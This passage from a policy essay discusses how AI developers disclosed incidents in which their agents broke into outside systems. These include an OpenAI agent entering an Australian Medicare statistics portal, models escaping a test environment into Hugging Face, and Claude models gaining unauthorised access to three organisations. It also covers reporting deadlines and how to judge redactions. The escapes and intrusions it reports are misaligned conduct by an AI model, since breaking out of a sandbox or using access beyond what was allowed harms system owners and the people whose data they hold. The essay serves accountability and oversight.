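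The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Investigators didn't start checking the flaw until after the weekend. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved several days.

Services Australia had the most to gain from earlier notice. It could have taken the portal offline, repaired it and searched its records for other intruders. The health institute could have checked the agent's failed attempts. Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026), so their operators could also have looked for signs of a breach. Patients could have done very little, and may not have needed to do anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that at that stage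 nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

Other AI developers could also have used the news. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. For its search, Anthropic needed to know what kind of thing had gone wrong, but not how to break into Hugging Face.

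The details of the Medicare flaw had to stay private until the agency had secured the portal. OpenAI explained in one sentence of its email that the server would carry out instructions from the public interface without an account or password. A skilled attacker who knew that and which portal it was would have had a good idea where to start. Even the portal's name could have attracted people to it. But OpenAI could safely have announced in August that one of its agents had broken into a government system, without naming the system or the country, while giving Services Australia the full account.

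Keeping the flaw from the portal's owner did not reduce the danger. At a rediscovery rate of 1% a day, the slow rate in the earlier exposure calculation, somebody else had about a 25% chance of finding it during those 29 days. Nobody knows the real rate for this portal, but an agent that was only looking for spending figures got in, so the flaw may not have been especially hard to find.

The breach of the statistics portal probably wasn't a critical safety incident in the legal sense, so the new American reporting deadlines wouldn't have applied. California's definition covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the breach had qualified and the limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule and by 27 August under California's,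 26 and 14 days before it did. But the California report would have gone to an office in California, and the list of bodies that office may share reports with includes no foreign agency.

Developers need a separate duty to tell the owner of any system their models break into, even if the damage looks minor. OpenAI stayed silent for almost as long as a traditional 90-day embargo, but the agency got none of that time to make repairs. Officials in Canberra also feared that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, because no publication date had been agreed. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

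### Whether a redaction protects the public or the company

Developers can argue that redactions protect the public by keeping a company's weak points from attackers. If developers had to publish everything, they might also investigate less or write less down. Critics can argue that redactions mainly protect companies from embarrassment, lawsuits and competition, and that security is an excuse. Both can be true of the same document, so it makes more sense to test particular redactions than to argue about a developer's motives in general.

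Readers can first check whether the stated reason for withholding a passage is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Public safety" could cover almost anything. A reviewer can check a claim such as "This passage describes a way past our biological classifiers that we have not yet closed", and it gives attackers only slightly more help. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the detailed reason to a reviewer and a general one to the public.

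Another way to judge a decision to withhold information is to consider what an adversary could do with it. After Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, published a follow-up letter listing questions that the company hadn't fully answered. Casar asked which models and dates were covered by the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed, and whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. An attacker could do almost nothing with those answers, so withholding them would be harder to justify on security grounds. He also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A full answer would give an attacker something like a map of those systems, so Anthropic would have good reason to give it only in private.

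An outside reviewer with the full text can apply the same test to passages the public can't see, and can judge whether a less detailed version would have been safe to publish. This would be the best way to settle the dispute over the incident Anthropic left out. The company may have needed to protect another organisation or keep an unfixed flaw secret, in which case the reviewer could confirm this in a sentence. If the reviewer found that the incident was merely embarrassing, Anthropic would have little excuse for not publishing at least an abstract account.

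Later release is perhaps the most revealing test of whether a developer withheld something for security or to avoid embarrassment. A security detail usually becomes less dangerous once the developer has repaired the weakness, but an embarrassing fact can stay embarrassing for years. Anthropic's account of the contractor platforms passes this test, since the company described the failure in some detail within months of closing the gap. It could also review its old redactions whenever it writes a new report, and either restore each passage or explain why publishing it would still be dangerous. SB 53 makes this possible by requiring developers to keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't require them ever to publish it.

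Some weaknesses can't be fixed, so waiting for a fix could justify permanent secrecy. In those cases the developer should at least release the parts of its report that don't reveal the weakness, such as how long it took to notice a failure and whom it told. For example, OpenAI could have published its dates for the Medicare breach as soon as the portal was secure. The dates wouldn't have helped anyone attack the portal, but they show that OpenAI waited at least 29 days to warn the portal's owner.
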